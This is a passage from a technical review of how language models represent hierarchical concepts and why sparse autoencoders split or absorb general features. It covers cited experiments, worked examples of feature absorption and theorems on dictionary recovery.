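Some kinds of concepts have directions that are not at right angles to each other. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) built 32 axes, such as beautiful–ugly and soft–hard, from the middle layers of Llama models, without whitening. If the axes had been at right angles, any three dimensions could have explained at most about 9% of the variation among them. The top three explained more than 45% in a 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in a 70-billion-parameter one. Steering a word towards "beautiful" also made the model rate it as softer, and across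 pairs of axes this side effect increased with the cosine between them. None of these axes is the parent of another, so the result does not contradict the hierarchical theory. But it means that the middle-layer activations used to train a dictionary will contain a good deal of overlap unrelated to hierarchy.

### An explanation from word counts

Suppose the geometry is real. It could still come from something much simpler than a taxonomy. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, start from the observation that words closer together in WordNet tend to appear near each other more often. "Tree" appears near "plant" more often than near "organism", for example. They measure this with

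$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of finding words $i$ and $j$ together within a short window of text, and $P_i$ and $P_j$ are their separate frequencies. The score is 0 if the words meet as often as chance would predict, and positive if they meet more often. In counts from English Wikipedia, the average score fell roughly exponentially with the number of WordNet links between two words.

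The scores for all pairs form a matrix. Each eigenvector of this matrix assigns a number to every word, and its eigenvalue measures how much that eigenvector contributes to the matrix. Word2vec, an older method that learns one vector for each word from its neighbours in text, approximately recovers the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

Nava and Wyart prove that if the score depends only on distance in a regular tree, and is positive and falls with distance, the patterns follow the tree from coarse to fine. Take a tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" beneath it, and then "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish". Their fitted curve for the score at distance $d$ is $1.967\,e^{-1.235 d}$. Filling in the seven-by-seven matrix with this curve gives these leading patterns:

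| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| All seven words have the same sign | 3.5 |
| Plants against animals | 2.7 |
| Flower against tree | 1.8 |
| Bird against fish | 1.8 |

The broad split comes before the narrow ones because it can draw on more words. "Plant", "flower" and "tree" all reinforce one another on one side, as do "animal", "bird" and "fish" on the other, while the split between birds and fish has only two words to work with. Nothing in the calculation knows that a bird is a kind of animal. (Related work applies the same approach to months and finds that they should lie on a circle, so word counts can also produce curved arrangements.)

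The predictions held for real vectors. Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees of 15 words beneath each suitable WordNet concept and compared the leading patterns in these words' vectors with those the theory predicts. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma-2B's unembeddings matched the predictions much better than shuffled versions did. The match in Gemma-2B did not depend on whitening.

Nava and Wyart then ran Park and colleagues' test for right angles on vectors built from the fitted curve, with no language model involved. The cosines between parents and refinements were close to 0 and similar to those from Gemma-2B. Nava and Wyart conclude that the right angles need not reflect any mechanism devoted to hierarchy.

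This conclusion seems right, but the experiment supports a slightly narrower one. The fitted curve takes WordNet distances as its input, so these vectors have the taxonomy built in. The experiment shows that a smooth decline with distance is enough to produce near-right angles. The evidence that real word counts contain such a decline comes from the Wikipedia measurements and the word2vec comparison, and it concerns averages over many pairs. Nava and Wyart also left out ambiguous words, and their theory covers word2vec, not transformer training. A stronger test would be to train a language model on text in which related words rarely appear together and see whether the geometry disappears.

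Whether a dictionary can find the geometry does not depend on where the geometry came from. If counts of nearby words put a "dog" component into the vectors for "corgi" and "poodle", a sparse autoencoder could still learn a latent for it. But if the geometry comes from these counts, it is weaker evidence that the model represents a taxonomy. The counts do not show which pairs of words have an is-a relation, so we would expect a model shaped by them to mix kinds with topics, as many of the published dictionary examples do.

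### Changing a concept's parent

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) edited activations to test whether the model uses any of this hierarchical structure when it answers questions about categories. Their method, Linear Hierarchical Encoding, works in the internal layers and can handle names that span several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth".

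The method starts with a prompt that pairs a child with its parent, such as Tokyo with Japan. In Llama 3.1 8B, it takes the activation vector for "Tokyo" at layer 12 and approximates its effect on the vector for "Japan" at layer 21 with an offset and a single matrix, which is averaged over eight training examples. Applying the matrix approximately in reverse turns each parent into a direction at layer 12. For example, Japan gives a direction for "part of Japan", and the activation vectors of Japanese cities should point along it.

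Sakata and colleagues fitted the matrices on some branches of each hierarchy and tested them on others. For locations, they fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. They kept only the links the model already got right in a multiple-choice quiz. Decoding accuracy is the share of children whose activation vector best matches the direction of the correct parent. Edit success is the share of cases in which subtracting the old parent's direction and adding a new one makes the new parent more probable than the old.

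| Domain | Example link | Llama 3.1 8B: decoding | Llama 3.1 8B: edits | Qwen3 14B: decoding | Qwen3 14B: edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Cairo → Egypt | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Research topics | Information retrieval → information systems | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.24 |
| Persons | Lionel Messi → soccer player | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.28 |
| Organizations | Toyota → automotive company | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.85 | 0.58 |
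| Organisms | Dolphin → Cetacea | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.76 | 0.12 |

Two controls support these results. When Sakata and colleagues shuffled the parent labels in the test, decoding accuracy fell below 0.02 in all four models. When they edited Llama 3.1 8B with random directions of the same length, edit success fell from 0.56 to 0.0014. The models' activations contain information about parents, and changing that information changes the answer in many cases.

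Only the organisms form a hierarchy of kinds throughout, as in zoology. Cairo is a part of Egypt, and Messi is an individual soccer player. In Qwen3 14B, a model from Alibaba, the organisms are also where the two scores differ most. The correct parent was readable from the activations 76% of the time, but edits succeeded only 12% of the time. One explanation is that the model stores the information but relies on something else to answer. But edit success also depends on the wording of the prompt. When plain sentences such as "a dolphin is a…" replaced multiple-choice questions, edit success for organisms in Llama 3.1 8B rose from 57% to 80%. In Qwen3 14B, the success rate of a cruder editing method, which averages the children's vectors, rose from 15% to 54%. So a low score on one prompt is weak evidence that a model does not use the information.

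The directions were also specific to each domain. A matrix fitted on one domain could often decode parents in another, but edits made with it rarely worked. Sakata and colleagues found that the domains' directions nonetheless formed similarly shaped clouds of points, which they take as a sign of a shared organization. However, some of the similarity may come from the processing, because the directions had been through the reversed matrix and an averaging step, while the ordinary nouns used as a baseline came straight from the model.

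The experiment most relevant to hierarchy changes only the direct parent and then checks the ancestors above it. If an edit moves Tokyo from Japan to France, the model should place it in Western Europe and Europe. If the edit moves Tokyo to China, the model should still place it in Eastern Asia and Asia.

In Llama 3.1 8B, edits meant to move a place to another country in the same region changed the country 42% of the time, and the region and continent stayed correct 85% of the time. An edit that does nothing would also preserve the region and continent, so edits meant to move a place to a country on another continent are more informative. These changed the country 30% of the time, the region 56% of the time and the continent 63% of the time, although they targeted only the country. Without an edit, such changes were rare. Across all five domains, about 35% of the required changes happened,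 and most failures left the model's top answer unchanged.

Edits tend to carry over to higher levels, but the continent changes more often than the country, which should not happen if the model worked out the continent from the country. The gap is larger for the 28 people in the test. When an edit should have changed both a person's occupation and the broader group above it, such as from golfer to physicist and so from athlete to scientist, the occupation changed for one person and the broader group for 20. Sakata and colleagues do not claim that their edits rewrite a whole tree or spread through it one step at a time. The pattern fits better with a broad component, such as "athlete", that an edit can shift without changing the narrower occupation.

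## Why an ordinary sparse dictionary loses general concepts

Even when a model's activations contain both a broad component such as "athlete" and a narrower one such as "golfer", a sparse autoencoder may lose some or all of the broad one. This happens because training penalizes less sparse codes, and activating a separate latent for the general concept alongside the specific one makes the code less sparse.

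### Splitting and composition

Bricken and colleagues named this effect feature splitting after they saw it in dictionaries of several sizes trained on a one-layer language model. Their smallest dictionary, with 512 latents, had one latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. A dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and one with 16,384 had many more.

Together, the three latents in the middle dictionary covered the same cases as the original latent. One fired mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until Bricken and colleagues decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encodes ordinary text. Their first clue was a string that decodes to six spaces. Splitting can therefore expose a real distinction that nobody had thought to look for, but the middle dictionary no longer had a single latent that covered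 all base64.

Latents also split in much larger models. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, a single "San Francisco" latent at about 1 million latents became two at 4 million and eleven at 34 million. The two larger dictionaries also had a group of earthquake latents with no counterpart nearby in the smallest, so splitting doesn't account for all of the growth, but it may account for most of it. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which a dictionary was doubled in size and only about a third of the larger dictionary's latents represented new concepts. The others represented much the same concepts as the smaller dictionary, more sparsely.

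Feature composition is a similar effect for concepts that have no parent-child relation, such as "red" and "triangle". Describing a red triangle takes two active latents if the dictionary has one for each property, but only one if it has a latent for "red triangle". To detect composition, Bussmann et al. and *Tree SAE* (2026) take the highest cosine between each latent's direction and any other's, then average these values over the dictionary. If "red" and "triangle" are at right angles and equally strong, the "red triangle" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them. A child latent whose direction includes its parent's would also raise the average, so this measure can't distinguish composition from the next problem.

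### Absorption in numbers

Suppose a parent feature, such as "dog", occurs alone on 20% of inputs and with its child, such as "corgi", on another 10%. The child never occurs without the parent. Let their directions $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, so that the activation vector is $p$ when the parent occurs alone, $p + c$ when both occur, and zero otherwise.

A faithful dictionary has one latent along $p$ and one along $c$. An absorbing dictionary keeps the latent along $p$ but points the second one along $p + c$:

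| Input | Share of inputs | Active in the faithful code | Active in the absorbing code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent alone | 20% | Parent latent | Parent latent |
| Parent and child | 10% | Both | Child latent only |
| Neither | 70% | None | None |
| Average active per input | | 0.4 | 0.3 |

Both codes reconstruct every input perfectly. The absorbing code is a quarter sparser, but its parent latent does not activate on a third of the inputs that contain the parent concept.

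The absorbing code would be harmless in practice if an SAE's encoder could not produce it, because the parent latent has to fire on "parent and not child". A linear encoder followed by ReLU can do this easily:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((p - c)\cdot x\big), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}\big(\sqrt{2}\,c\cdot x\big)$$

When $x = p$, the first latent has strength 1 and the second has strength 0. When $x = p + c$, the two parts of the first latent's score cancel to 0, and the second latent has strength $\sqrt{2}$. The second latent's unit direction is $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$, so the decoder returns exactly $p + c$.

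The L1 penalty also falls. The faithful code has an average total strength of $0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 2 = 0.40$, and the absorbing code has $0.2 \times 1 + 0.1 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.34$. L1 falls less than L0 because the combined vector is longer than either of its parts.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, gave feature absorption its name and proved a more general version. In their family of codes, the parent's encoder reads $p - \delta c$ and the child's direction is $c + \delta p$, where $\delta$ runs from 0 (faithful) to 1 (fully absorbing). Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, while the sparsity cost falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Their cost ignores the length of the child's direction, so in this example it would drop from 0.40 to 0.30. With the correction that Templeton and colleagues used, which multiplies each strength by the length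 of its direction, the cost is

$$0.2 + 0.1\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}\right)$$

This also falls all the way, from 0.40 to 0.34. An SAE that started with the correct answer could therefore slide into absorption without its loss ever rising. (The proof compares only codes within this family, so it doesn't show that full absorption is the best possible code.)

Absorption makes a hierarchy harder to find. In the example, the child concept always implies the parent, but the activation coverage is zero, so a search for latents that fire together would miss the pair. Their directions are still related, with a cosine of 0.71. The error is that the parent latent doesn't fire when the child latent does. The child's direction isn't clearly wrong, since a child's vector also includes its parent's in Park and colleagues' geometry.

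Splitting can be the extreme case of absorption, in which the general latent disappears. Suppose punctuation marks make up 30% of inputs, divided equally between commas, periods and question marks. A faithful code uses two latents on each of these inputs, one for "punctuation" and one for the particular mark, for an average of 0.6 active latents per input. If each specific latent includes the punctuation direction, the average falls to 0.3 and the general latent never fires. When a general concept sometimes occurs without any specific concept that has its own latent, absorption leaves gaps in where the general latent fires but doesn't eliminate it.

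### Absorption in trained toy SAEs

Chanin and colleagues checked that training finds these codes. They generated activations from four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, one active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each, and trained an SAE with four latents and an L1 penalty on them. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When one of the rarer features occurred only with the common one, the common feature's latent stopped firing on those inputs, and the rarer feature's latent added the common feature's direction to its own. The SAE still recovered the two features that remained independent.

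Chanin and colleagues also loosened the assumptions, because real features are messier. In one test, the child occurred without its parent 5% of the time. The parent latent then fired at a strength of 0.67 when both were present, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. In another, the parent's strength varied from input to input. The parent latent fired at 0.22 when parent and child both had strength 1, and did not fire when the parent's strength dropped to 0.75. They call this partial absorption.

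Removing the L1 penalty doesn't prevent absorption. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents per input, showed the same pattern when trained on twelve features with one parent-child pair. When absorption leaves one latent inactive, another can activate in its place and reduce the reconstruction error.

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes a different problem, in which a dictionary has too few latents to represent two correlated features separately and blends them into a single latent.

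### The first-letter experiments

Measuring absorption in a language model requires a parent concept whose members are known with certainty. Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word, so "starts with S" is a parent and individual words such as "short" can be its children. They gave Google's Gemma 2-2B a prompt with a few words and their first letters, followed by a new word, and took the activation vector at the new word. For dictionaries, they mainly used Google DeepMind's publicly released Gemma Scope SAEs, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

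The study used two kinds of probe, both simple classifiers trained with labels. A linear probe for each letter takes the whole activation vector as input and shows what information about the letter the activation contains. Its weights give a direction for a feature such as "starts with S". A $k$-sparse probe uses only $k$ latents, chosen for how well they predict the letter, to show which latents carry that information.

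No single latent in any of the SAEs matched the linear probe. At low L0, the best latent for a letter was usually right when it fired but missed many words beginning with that letter. At high L0, it fired on more of those words but also on many that began with other letters.

In one layer-3 SAE with an L0 of 59, latent 6510 seemed to be a good detector of words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's firings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) But it did not fire on "short", and another latent, 1085, fired on variants of that word instead. The direction of latent 1085 had a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's, but it fired about five times as strongly as latent 6510 did on other words. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction on "short"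 as latent 6510 did on other words.

Chanin and colleagues then tested whether the model used that contribution. Setting latent 1085 to zero sharply reduced the model's preference for S over the other letters, and no other latent had nearly as large an effect. After they removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. This is much better evidence than the cosine, since a small overlap between two directions can be accidental.

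They turned this case into a detection rule:

1. Find the main latents for a letter. Start with the best one, and add another whenever it raises the sparse probe's F1 score by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splits, such as one latent for capital L and one for lowercase l.
2. Collect the words that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
3. For each such word, estimate how much setting each latent to zero would hurt the model's answer. Count an absorption if the most important latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect beats the runner-up's by at least 1.0, measured in logits.

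The absorption rate is the number of absorptions divided by the number of words the linear probe gets right. The rule is conservative because it ignores cases in which several latents absorb the concept together or the main latent still fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later position, so changing the word's own activation has little effect.

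Absorption appeared in every SAE they tested, including smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate varied a lot between letters, and it was higher in larger dictionaries and at lower L0, as expected from the arithmetic. One likely reason for the effect of size is that a larger dictionary has latents for rarer words. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary with $N$ working latents had roughly even odds of including a concept that appeared about once in $N$ tokens of training data. Each word that gains its own latent is another word on which a general latent may fail to fire.

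Raising L0 reduces absorption but makes the first-letter latents fire on more words that start with other letters. Chanin and colleagues conclude that adjusting the dictionary's size and sparsity is not enough to eliminate absorption.

### From an experiment to a standard score

Karvonen and colleagues adapted the rule for SAEBench so that it would work at every layer and detect partial absorption. They dropped the step of setting latents to zero. Instead, they measure how much each latent contributes along the linear probe's direction, which is the latent's strength times the dot product of its direction with the probe's. Let $M$ be the total contribution of the main latents and $A$ the total from other latents that contribute positively. For a word on which the main latents supply less of the probe direction than the original activation contains,

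$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{A}{A + M}$$

Otherwise the score is 0. The SAE's overall score is the average over all test words that the probe classifies correctly.

If $p$ is the probe direction in the worked example above, the fully absorbing code has $M = 0$ and $A = 1$ on inputs with both features, so the score is 1. On inputs with the parent alone, the score is 0. The average over the parent's cases is one third, which equals the share of those cases where the parent latent does not fire. With $\delta = 0.5$, the parent latent fires on all of its cases, so the original rule would detect no absorption, but the SAEBench score would be one sixth.

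The new score is more sensitive, but it shows less about the model because it doesn't test whether the model uses the absorbing latent's contribution. The default settings also have no minimum cosine and no limit on how many latents can count towards $A$. Any active latent that happens to point slightly along the probe's direction adds to the score, so a small positive value may partly reflect accidental overlap. Differences between SAEs are more reliable than the absolute scores.

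When Karvonen and colleagues compared dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption worsened with size in every architecture they tested, though only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, whose first latents are also trained to reconstruct the input without the rest. Absorption was again lower at higher L0.

### What spelling can say about meaning

First letters make a good test of the mechanism because each word has exactly one, the labels are indisputable, and the vocabulary supplies thousands of examples. The linear probes also show that the letter information is present in the activations, so its absence can't explain why a latent fails to fire. The derivation of absorption uses only the firing pattern, so it should apply to "corgi" and "dog" as much as to "short" and "starts with S".

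The rate of absorption may differ between spelling and animals, because it depends on how common the parent and child are, how strongly the model represents each, and how reliably they occur together. A spelling test also has only one level of parent above the word, while a corgi is a dog, a mammal and an animal, so an SAE could do well on first letters and still lose "mammal". The rate may also differ between models. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores that rely on labelled concepts, including absorption, behaved quite differently on the much smaller Pythia-160M, which they attribute to weaker representations of concepts such as spelling.

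Bussmann and colleagues found some evidence of this loss with real categories in children's stories. One latent in a 300-latent dictionary fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. The corresponding latent in a 1,000-latent dictionary no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) extended the absorption score to ten families of concepts, including animals, countries, colours, languages and months. They tested members of each family in ordinary text rather than in a list of words. On GPT-2 Small, the best SAE with one direction per latent had a mean family absorption of 46.4%. So absorption is not confined to spelling, and it may be worse for categories of meaning.

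Some features may need several dimensions. In Mistral-7B, for example, the activations for the twelve months form a ring, which takes at least two dimensions to describe. Each latent in a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has only one direction, so an SAE that can use only one active latent for the month must place many latents around the ring. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that the number needed grows at least in proportion to the required accuracy, so halving the permitted error roughly doubles the minimum. The minimum grows faster for higher-dimensional features.

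They replaced single latents with groups of six directions that switch on and off together, keeping the total number of directions the same. Mean family absorption fell to 23.9%, though reconstruction got somewhat worse. With groups of two, absorption was 43.4%. This fits their explanation, but a group of six also has room for a parent direction and several of its children, and they scored each group as one unit. Measured absorption could therefore have fallen similarly just because parents and children were in the same group.

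### A defect or a clue

Bussmann and colleagues treat splitting, absorption and composition as distortions. If the model uses a general feature for punctuation and the dictionary has only separate latents for commas, periods and question marks, the dictionary misrepresents how the model works. Absorption is worse in one respect, because the general latent is still there and seems reliable. Chanin and colleagues warn against relying on such a latent to detect bias or deception. Someone who inspects only the texts that activate it most strongly would miss those where the concept is present but the latent doesn't activate.

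Bricken and colleagues are less concerned about splitting. They conjecture that an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, many of them in tight clusters of similar directions. A small dictionary covers each cluster with a coarser latent, summarizing the model. On this view, the general latent is an approximation, and replacing it with specific ones is an improvement. Chanin and colleagues also accept that splitting is not necessarily a problem if the pieces are easy to identify.

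The disagreement is over whether the model has a "punctuation" feature plus a smaller refinement for each mark, or one feature per mark, with directions that happen to be close together. If every mark has its own refinement, the two accounts imply exactly the same activation vectors, so the activations alone can't settle the question. A dictionary that reconstructs them perfectly is compatible with either account.

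Interventions can help show whether a dictionary has hidden a general concept that the model uses. When Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent for "short", the latent lost its effect on the model's answer. That suggests the model uses a shared "starts with S" direction, and that the dictionary had hidden a real parent. This evidence comes from only one word in one task. An equivalent test for meaning would remove the "dog" component from a "corgi" latent and check whether the model still treats a corgi as a dog.

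Even if splitting is a defect, it leaves evidence that could help recover the hierarchy. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes and linked latents that fired similarly, which let them trace general latents to more specific ones in larger dictionaries. For example, a latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose had a more specific version for machine learning, which predicted words such as "dataset" and "classifier". But latents merged as well as split from one size to the next, so the links did not form a tree. Still larger dictionaries may make some of this matching unnecessary, since Peng and colleagues report that lost parent latents can return in them.

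Chanin and colleagues suggest using absorption to find links between parent and child latents. In the worked example, the parent's encoder contains $-c$, while the child's direction contains $+p$. This asymmetry shows that the two latents are linked and which one is the parent, even though they never fire together. Chanin and colleagues caution that encoders and decoders can differ for other reasons.

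Both approaches could mistake sections of a continuous curve for separate concepts. Splitting the ring of months into twelve latents would give sensible children of "month", because months are distinct and have names. But Dalili and Mahdavi also found that Mistral-7B represents ages along a curve. If latents divided up that curve, each would cover a range of ages, and a procedure that treated every split as a parent with children would record those ranges as kinds of age.

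## Whether larger dictionaries recover both levels

Peng and colleagues predict that an ordinary SAE will contain both a "dog" latent and a "corgi" latent if it is large enough and has a suitable L0. Feature splitting suggests that a growing dictionary will keep replacing general latents with specific ones, but on their account the general ones eventually come back. They derive this prediction from a formal version of the linear representation hypothesis, with proofs verified in the proof checker Lean, and test it on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

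### The atomic theory

The theory's one postulate is a strict form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every vector is an exact sum of at most $K$ of $M$ fixed directions, with positive strengths. Peng and colleagues call the corresponding features atoms. The directions must also differ enough that two different sets of strengths, each with at most $K$ nonzero entries, never produce the same vector. Formally, if the columns of $A$ are the directions, there is a fixed $\gamma > 0$ such that $\lVert Av \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert$ for every $v$ with at most $2K$ nonzero entries.

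Could a different list describe the same vectors just as well? The first theorem assumes that every combination of $K$ atoms occurs, with strengths that vary freely. It then follows that:

- No dictionary can describe every vector exactly with fewer than $K$ active entries.
- A dictionary with fewer than $M$ entries needs at least $2K$ active entries on some inputs.
- A dictionary that matches both $M$ and $K$ contains the same atoms, perhaps in a different order.

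Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by coining "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would then need two words, "sidewalktree" and one for "no sidewalk".

The theorem shows that atoms are unique if the postulate holds, but not that they exist. As stated, it also doesn't apply to a hierarchy, because "corgi" never occurs without "dog".

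### What a small dictionary should recover

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than $M$. The second theorem, the recovery principle, covers a dictionary with $m$ latents, at most $K$ of them active, whose reconstruction error is within a constant factor of the best possible for its size. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom $i$ is active. The dictionary recovers the atom if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

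where $T(m)$, the tail mass, is the sum of the $p$ values for all atoms outside the $m$ most common. This is the same as the average number of active atoms per input that fall outside the top $m$. If there is one such atom per thousand inputs on average, the theorem covers atoms that are active on at least $C$ inputs per thousand. As $m$ grows, the tail mass shrinks and the guarantee extends to rarer atoms.

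There are three further assumptions. Exactly $K$ atoms are active on every input; for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other; and the strengths spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. The second assumption is needed because nothing could separate two atoms that always occur together.

The guarantee is weak. If the frequency of atoms falls with the square of their rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows only with the square root of $m$, so making the dictionary 32 times larger raises that number only about 5.7 times. With the values used in the proof, the constant $C$ also exceeds $10^{180}$ even for $K = 8$, so the theorem describes a tendency and can't certify any dictionary that someone might train. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose, and recovered a much larger share of atoms in simulations.

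### One parent and two children

The third theorem extends the principle to families of three atoms, a parent and two children, such as "dog" with "corgi" and "poodle". Whenever a family is active, the parent and exactly one child are active. Each child accounts for at least a minimum share of the parent's cases, and the strengths of parent and child vary over the whole range. The frequency condition is the same as before, except that it counts families, and a dictionary of $m$ latents has room for $m/3$ of them. If the condition holds, the dictionary has a separate latent for each of the three atoms that fires on nearly the same inputs as that atom.

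The proof relies on what different inputs have in common. Inputs about corgis lie in the plane spanned by the "dog" and "corgi" directions, and inputs about poodles lie in the plane spanned by "dog" and "poodle". An accurate dictionary needs latents that span both planes, and the planes meet along the "dog" direction. So the second child, "poodle", makes it possible to isolate the parent, "dog". The same argument doesn't isolate the "corgi" direction, because "corgi" never occurs outside the first plane.

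The theorem does not cover a parent that sometimes occurs alone, as "dog" does in text that mentions no breed. The worked example of absorption has such a parent, so the theorem does not contradict it.

### Why the child's direction is not unique

For a parent $i$ and child $j$, the following holds for any number $\lambda$:

$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i)$$

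The right-hand side adds $\lambda z_j a_i$ to the parent's part and subtracts it from the child's. Suppose "dog" has strength 0.8, "corgi" has strength 0.5, and $\lambda = 0.4$. The parent's strength becomes $0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 1.0$, and the child's direction becomes $a_{\text{corgi}} - 0.4\,a_{\text{dog}}$. The total is still $0.8\,a_{\text{dog}} + 0.5\,a_{\text{corgi}}$.

If $\lambda$ is zero or positive, each latent fires on exactly the same inputs as before, because the child never occurs without the parent. But the child's direction depends on $\lambda$. If the two original directions are at right angles, the new pair has a cosine of about −0.37. This is a problem for any method that finds parents and children by comparing the directions of latents, since the angle partly reflects an arbitrary choice of $\lambda$.

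Negative values of $\lambda$ bring back absorption. With $\lambda = -1$, the child's direction becomes $a_{\text{corgi}} + a_{\text{dog}}$ and the parent's strength becomes $z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{corgi}}$. If both strengths are 1, the parent latent is zero on corgis. If "corgi" is stronger than "dog", this code can't reproduce the input, because the parent's strength would have to be negative and SAE latents can't be.

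More generally, a negative $\lambda$ works only if the child is never more than $1/|\lambda|$ times as strong as its parent. If the child can be up to twice as strong, $\lambda = -0.5$ still works and the parent can be partly absorbed. Peng and colleagues rule out every negative value by assuming that the two strengths can take any combination of values between 0 and 1, so the child is sometimes many times stronger.

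Real features may not behave like this. If strength measures evidence, a parent should be at least as strong as its child, and full absorption would be possible again. The simulations by Peng and colleagues don't settle the question, because they drew both strengths independently from the same range, so the child is stronger half the time.

### Tests on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on vectors from Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and NVIDIA's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using about 90 million texts. They allowed 32 active latents in dictionaries with up to 4,096 latents, 64 in dictionaries with up to 32,768, and 128 in the two largest.

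The first test was whether latents in smaller dictionaries persist in larger ones. Two latents counted as a match if their directions had a cosine of at least 0.7, which unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions almost never reach. In the 4,096-latent dictionaries, 72.6% of latents for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger dictionaries. At 32,768 latents, the shares were lower, at 48.5% and 38.9%, even though only two dictionaries were larger. For comparison, two Gemini dictionaries of this size that differed only in their random seed shared 54.5% of their latents. Latents that fired more often were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts.

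Dictionaries with 16,384 latents each, trained on different collections of text, also shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method without a sparsity constraint, the overlap was at most 15% and usually about 1%.

These results are good evidence against the idea that larger dictionaries replace everything with something more specific. They say less about hierarchy, since a persistent latent could belong to any level. For that, Peng and colleagues used three labelled hierarchies:

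| Hierarchy | Examples | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 200,000 English words | 26 first letters, 216 two-letter prefixes |
| Geography | 69,182 cities | 6 continents, 87 countries |
| Organisms | 382,781 names for 123,495 species | 499 groups, from kingdom to genus |

For each category, they used half the examples to choose the single latent and threshold that best matched the label, and the other half to calculate an F1 score. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at 65,536 or 131,072 latents. The number of adjacent parent-child pairs in which both categories had a good latent also tended to rise with dictionary size.

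Peng and colleagues used labels to pick the parent and child latents separately, so the test shows that a dictionary contains both but not that anyone could find the link between them without labels. In the geography test, a continent latent and a country latent could also both score well without ever firing on the same text, because continents were scored on the question "what continent is [city] in" and countries on "what country is [city] in". The researchers embedded these questions because no dictionary reliably detected the continent without such questions.

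### The fall and return of "a"

The most direct evidence of a lost parent coming back is the prefix "a" in the Gemini dictionaries. The table gives the share of words on which the best "a" latent fired, for four of the prefixes beneath it:

| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

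In the dictionary with 2,048 latents, the prefixes "ab", "ap" and "as" each had their own latent, and the "a" latent missed most words starting with them. It still fired on every word starting with "ah", the rarest of the four prefixes and the only one without its own latent. With 131,072 latents, all four prefixes had their own latents, and the "a" latent fired on nearly all the words starting with them. For several other letters, the share of words that the letter's latent fired on also fell and then rose as the dictionary grew.

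However, the largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents as the one with 2,048 latents, so size was not the only difference. When Peng and colleagues retrained smaller dictionaries with 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. That seems right, and it changes the practical advice, because allowing more active latents may preserve the parent without a bigger dictionary.

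### Extracting links without labels

Peng and colleagues also searched the largest Gemini dictionary for hierarchy without using labels, and found 114,762 parent-child pairs. They counted a latent as active above a strength of 0.05, and kept a pair if it met these conditions:

1. The child was active on at least 100 texts, parent and child were active together on at least 100, and the parent was active on more texts than the child.
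2. Activation coverage was at least 70%, even at the lower end of its 95% confidence interval.
3. The child was active on at most half of the parent's texts.
4. Coverage was at least five times the parent's overall firing rate.

This left 154,316 pairs. The researchers then removed shortcuts, such as a direct link from "food" to "cheddar" when "food" already led to "cheddar" through "cheese".

The fourth condition removes latents that are active almost everywhere, but the procedure still can't distinguish a kind from a topic. "Dog" and "British royal family" would both pass as parents in the made-up corgi example, given ten times as much text. *Tree SAE* gives examples of latents in trained dictionaries that have high coverage but no apparent relation to each other.

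The published food hierarchy, which Peng and colleagues picked by hand, also has this mixture. The entries under "food" include cheeses and sausages, but also Burger King and a latent for the standard sentence about Percent Daily Values on nutrition labels.

### Pets, dogs and cats

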